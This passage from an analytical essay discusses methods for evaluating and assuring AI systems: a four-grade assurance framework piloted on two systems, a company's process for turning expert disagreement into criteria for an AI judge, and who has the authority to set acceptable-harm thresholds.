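At the end, however, the assessor combines everything into one of four grades. The lowest means she didn't get enough access to judge. The others mean the system falls short of the baseline, meets the baseline but not best practice, or meets best practice. A separate grade for poor access is a good idea because it avoids a problem with Canada's form, which gives a team the lowest risk score when the team doesn't know an answer. The single grade for everything else is more debatable, because the framework gives each subject equal weight, which is also a judgement about what matters.

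The researchers tried their process on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, and the private company that owned it had already withdrawn it. They interviewed four people there and learned that managers had pushed for the project to show that they were doing something with AI. One employee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The second system, a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, including a user who wanted to know how the system affected people but had no way to find out.

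In both cases the interviews uncovered problems that an accuracy test would have missed. But the researchers used the first trial to help design the rating scale, so it wasn't an independent test. They collected no data, performance records or documents about outcomes in either trial, which left half of their first requirement largely untested. They also didn't interview anyone from the affected communities. One of the housing agency's users doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions.

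The six expert interviews were mostly encouraging. Three experts worked or had worked in financial services, two were lawyers in the car industry, and one was a director at a non-profit organisation. After a ten-minute presentation, most found the framework comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. Three expected errors, for example because assessors might judge the same facts differently. One found the framework too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance.

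The experts were giving opinions about a process they had not used. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a real test of effectiveness would follow organisations over several years, with a comparison group. A cheaper first step would be to have two teams grade the same system separately. NIST helped fund the work, as did a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

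### Turning expert disagreement into criteria

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, want to convert experts' reasoning into rules that an AI judge can apply to thousands of answers. Most of them work for Forum AI, which sells this kind of evaluation. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reported that Goldfarb co-founded the company, that it charges a monthly fee, and that its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore gain if readers accept their argument that AI companies can't credibly evaluate themselves and need independent experts.

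Their method starts with interviews in which senior experts assess real AI answers and explain their reasoning. Staff turn the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards separately to a set of answers, and the company measures how well they agree. If they keep disagreeing about a standard, the company looks for unclear wording and revises it. Some disagreements remain because reasonable people hold different views, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism". A larger group then discusses the case and, if necessary, decides by majority vote. Finally, engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels as well as it can.

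The first application was AI reporting of political news. In each test, two experts worked independently:

| What they judged | Agreement between experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | AI judge's match with the final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

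F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge misses cases or raises false alarms. The company's minimum for agreement between experts was 0.67, so the political-lean standard narrowly failed. The other results suggest that with detailed rules, experts can agree much more than the psychiatrists did, although classifying a news source is easier than judging advice to a suicidal person.

In finding bad sources, the judge also agreed with the experts more than two AI agents without expert guidance did (Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03). But the agents had to invent their own rating scales, while the experts had defined a "bad" source to include commercial and informal ones. An agent with a different but defensible definition would have scored lower. The comparison shows that the judge learned the experts' rules, which is useful, but not that those rules are right.

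Agreement was also weaker for overall scores. The correlation between the judge's rankings and the experts' was 0.76 for individual sources but only 0.37 for whole answers, possibly because averages for whole answers lie close together and are harder to rank. A buyer who saw only the overall score would still be relying on the weaker result.

Some of the rules for neutrality settle disputed questions. For example, if a user asks for an argument in favour of one side, providing it counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. Someone who thinks an AI system should always mention the other side would reject that rule. Goldfarb and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree with their definitions, and they publish the standards to make that disagreement possible.

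The main weakness is that every disagreement is reduced to one label. If six of eleven experts vote that an answer is neutral, the AI judge gets the same label as if all eleven had agreed. The paper acknowledges that this discards ambiguity that may be meaningful, and that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels. The designers plan to mark disputed cases in future, and a buyer could then require a human decision on them.

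### If a tool records every view, who decides?

An employer has to either buy a product or not. If the designer provides only separate scores, minority opinions and undecided claims, a manager could fairly complain that the tool doesn't lead to a decision.

But many disagreements don't affect the decision. In the dispute over career gaps, the proposed limits were 0, 2 and 5 points. If a product takes off 6 points for a gap, it fails under all three limits, and the team can reject it without settling the argument. If it takes off 3, the result depends on the limit, so someone has to choose one. The record shows which cases need that choice.

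A tool can also use a rule to combine separate views into a decision. It might require a second review whenever any rater gives a 1, or block a launch if two out of three raters do. The first rule catches more dangerous responses but gives one unusually strict rater a lot of power. Choosing between the rules is a value judgement, but the team can make it openly and before it knows which product will benefit.

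Marking a claim "undecided" in Oliveira and Dalkir's sheet is risky, because an awkward claim could stay that way for years. A designer can prevent this with a deadline and a temporary rule. For example, the firm might apply the 2-point limit until September, when the personnel director must confirm or change it.

Oliveira and Dalkir say that regulation, culture and an organisation's own policies establish what counts as acceptable, so the authority to set a limit comes from outside the measurement. The law comes first, so a firm can't allow illegal discrimination. Where the law leaves room, the firm's management can set limits for its own purchases. Experts can tell management how many qualified people each limit would exclude, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how many are too many. The vendor shouldn't set the limit, because it profits if the product passes.

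Statistical conventions can't supply this authority either. A minimum of 0.67 for agreement between experts is a standard for how reliable their ratings are, not for how much harm is acceptable. Kim and colleagues based their "baseline" on earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems, so it is informed advice that a regulator or a customer could adopt as a requirement.

Saeri and colleagues show how much depends on such choices. They report that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but note that 10% is only a reference point and "not an objective threshold". During pilot testing, they also raised the minimum financial loss that counts as a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. More outcomes would have counted as catastrophes under the lower figure.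 The researchers argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk management systems. A panel of experts can't impose that limit on AI, but a government could adopt it.

Management's authority over a purchase also doesn't mean that applicants have accepted the risk. The firm can give them some influence by asking disability groups to comment before it sets the limit, publishing the limit, and telling rejected applicants how to challenge a decision.

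The proposition sheet could record all of this in an extra field. For the career-gap criterion, the entry would show that the personnel director set the limit at 2 points under the firm's recruitment policy, after hearing from the disability officer and the head of engineering. If a court later ruled that any penalty for an illness-related gap was illegal, the team would find the criterion through its legal references and change the limit for those gaps to zero, whatever the director preferred.
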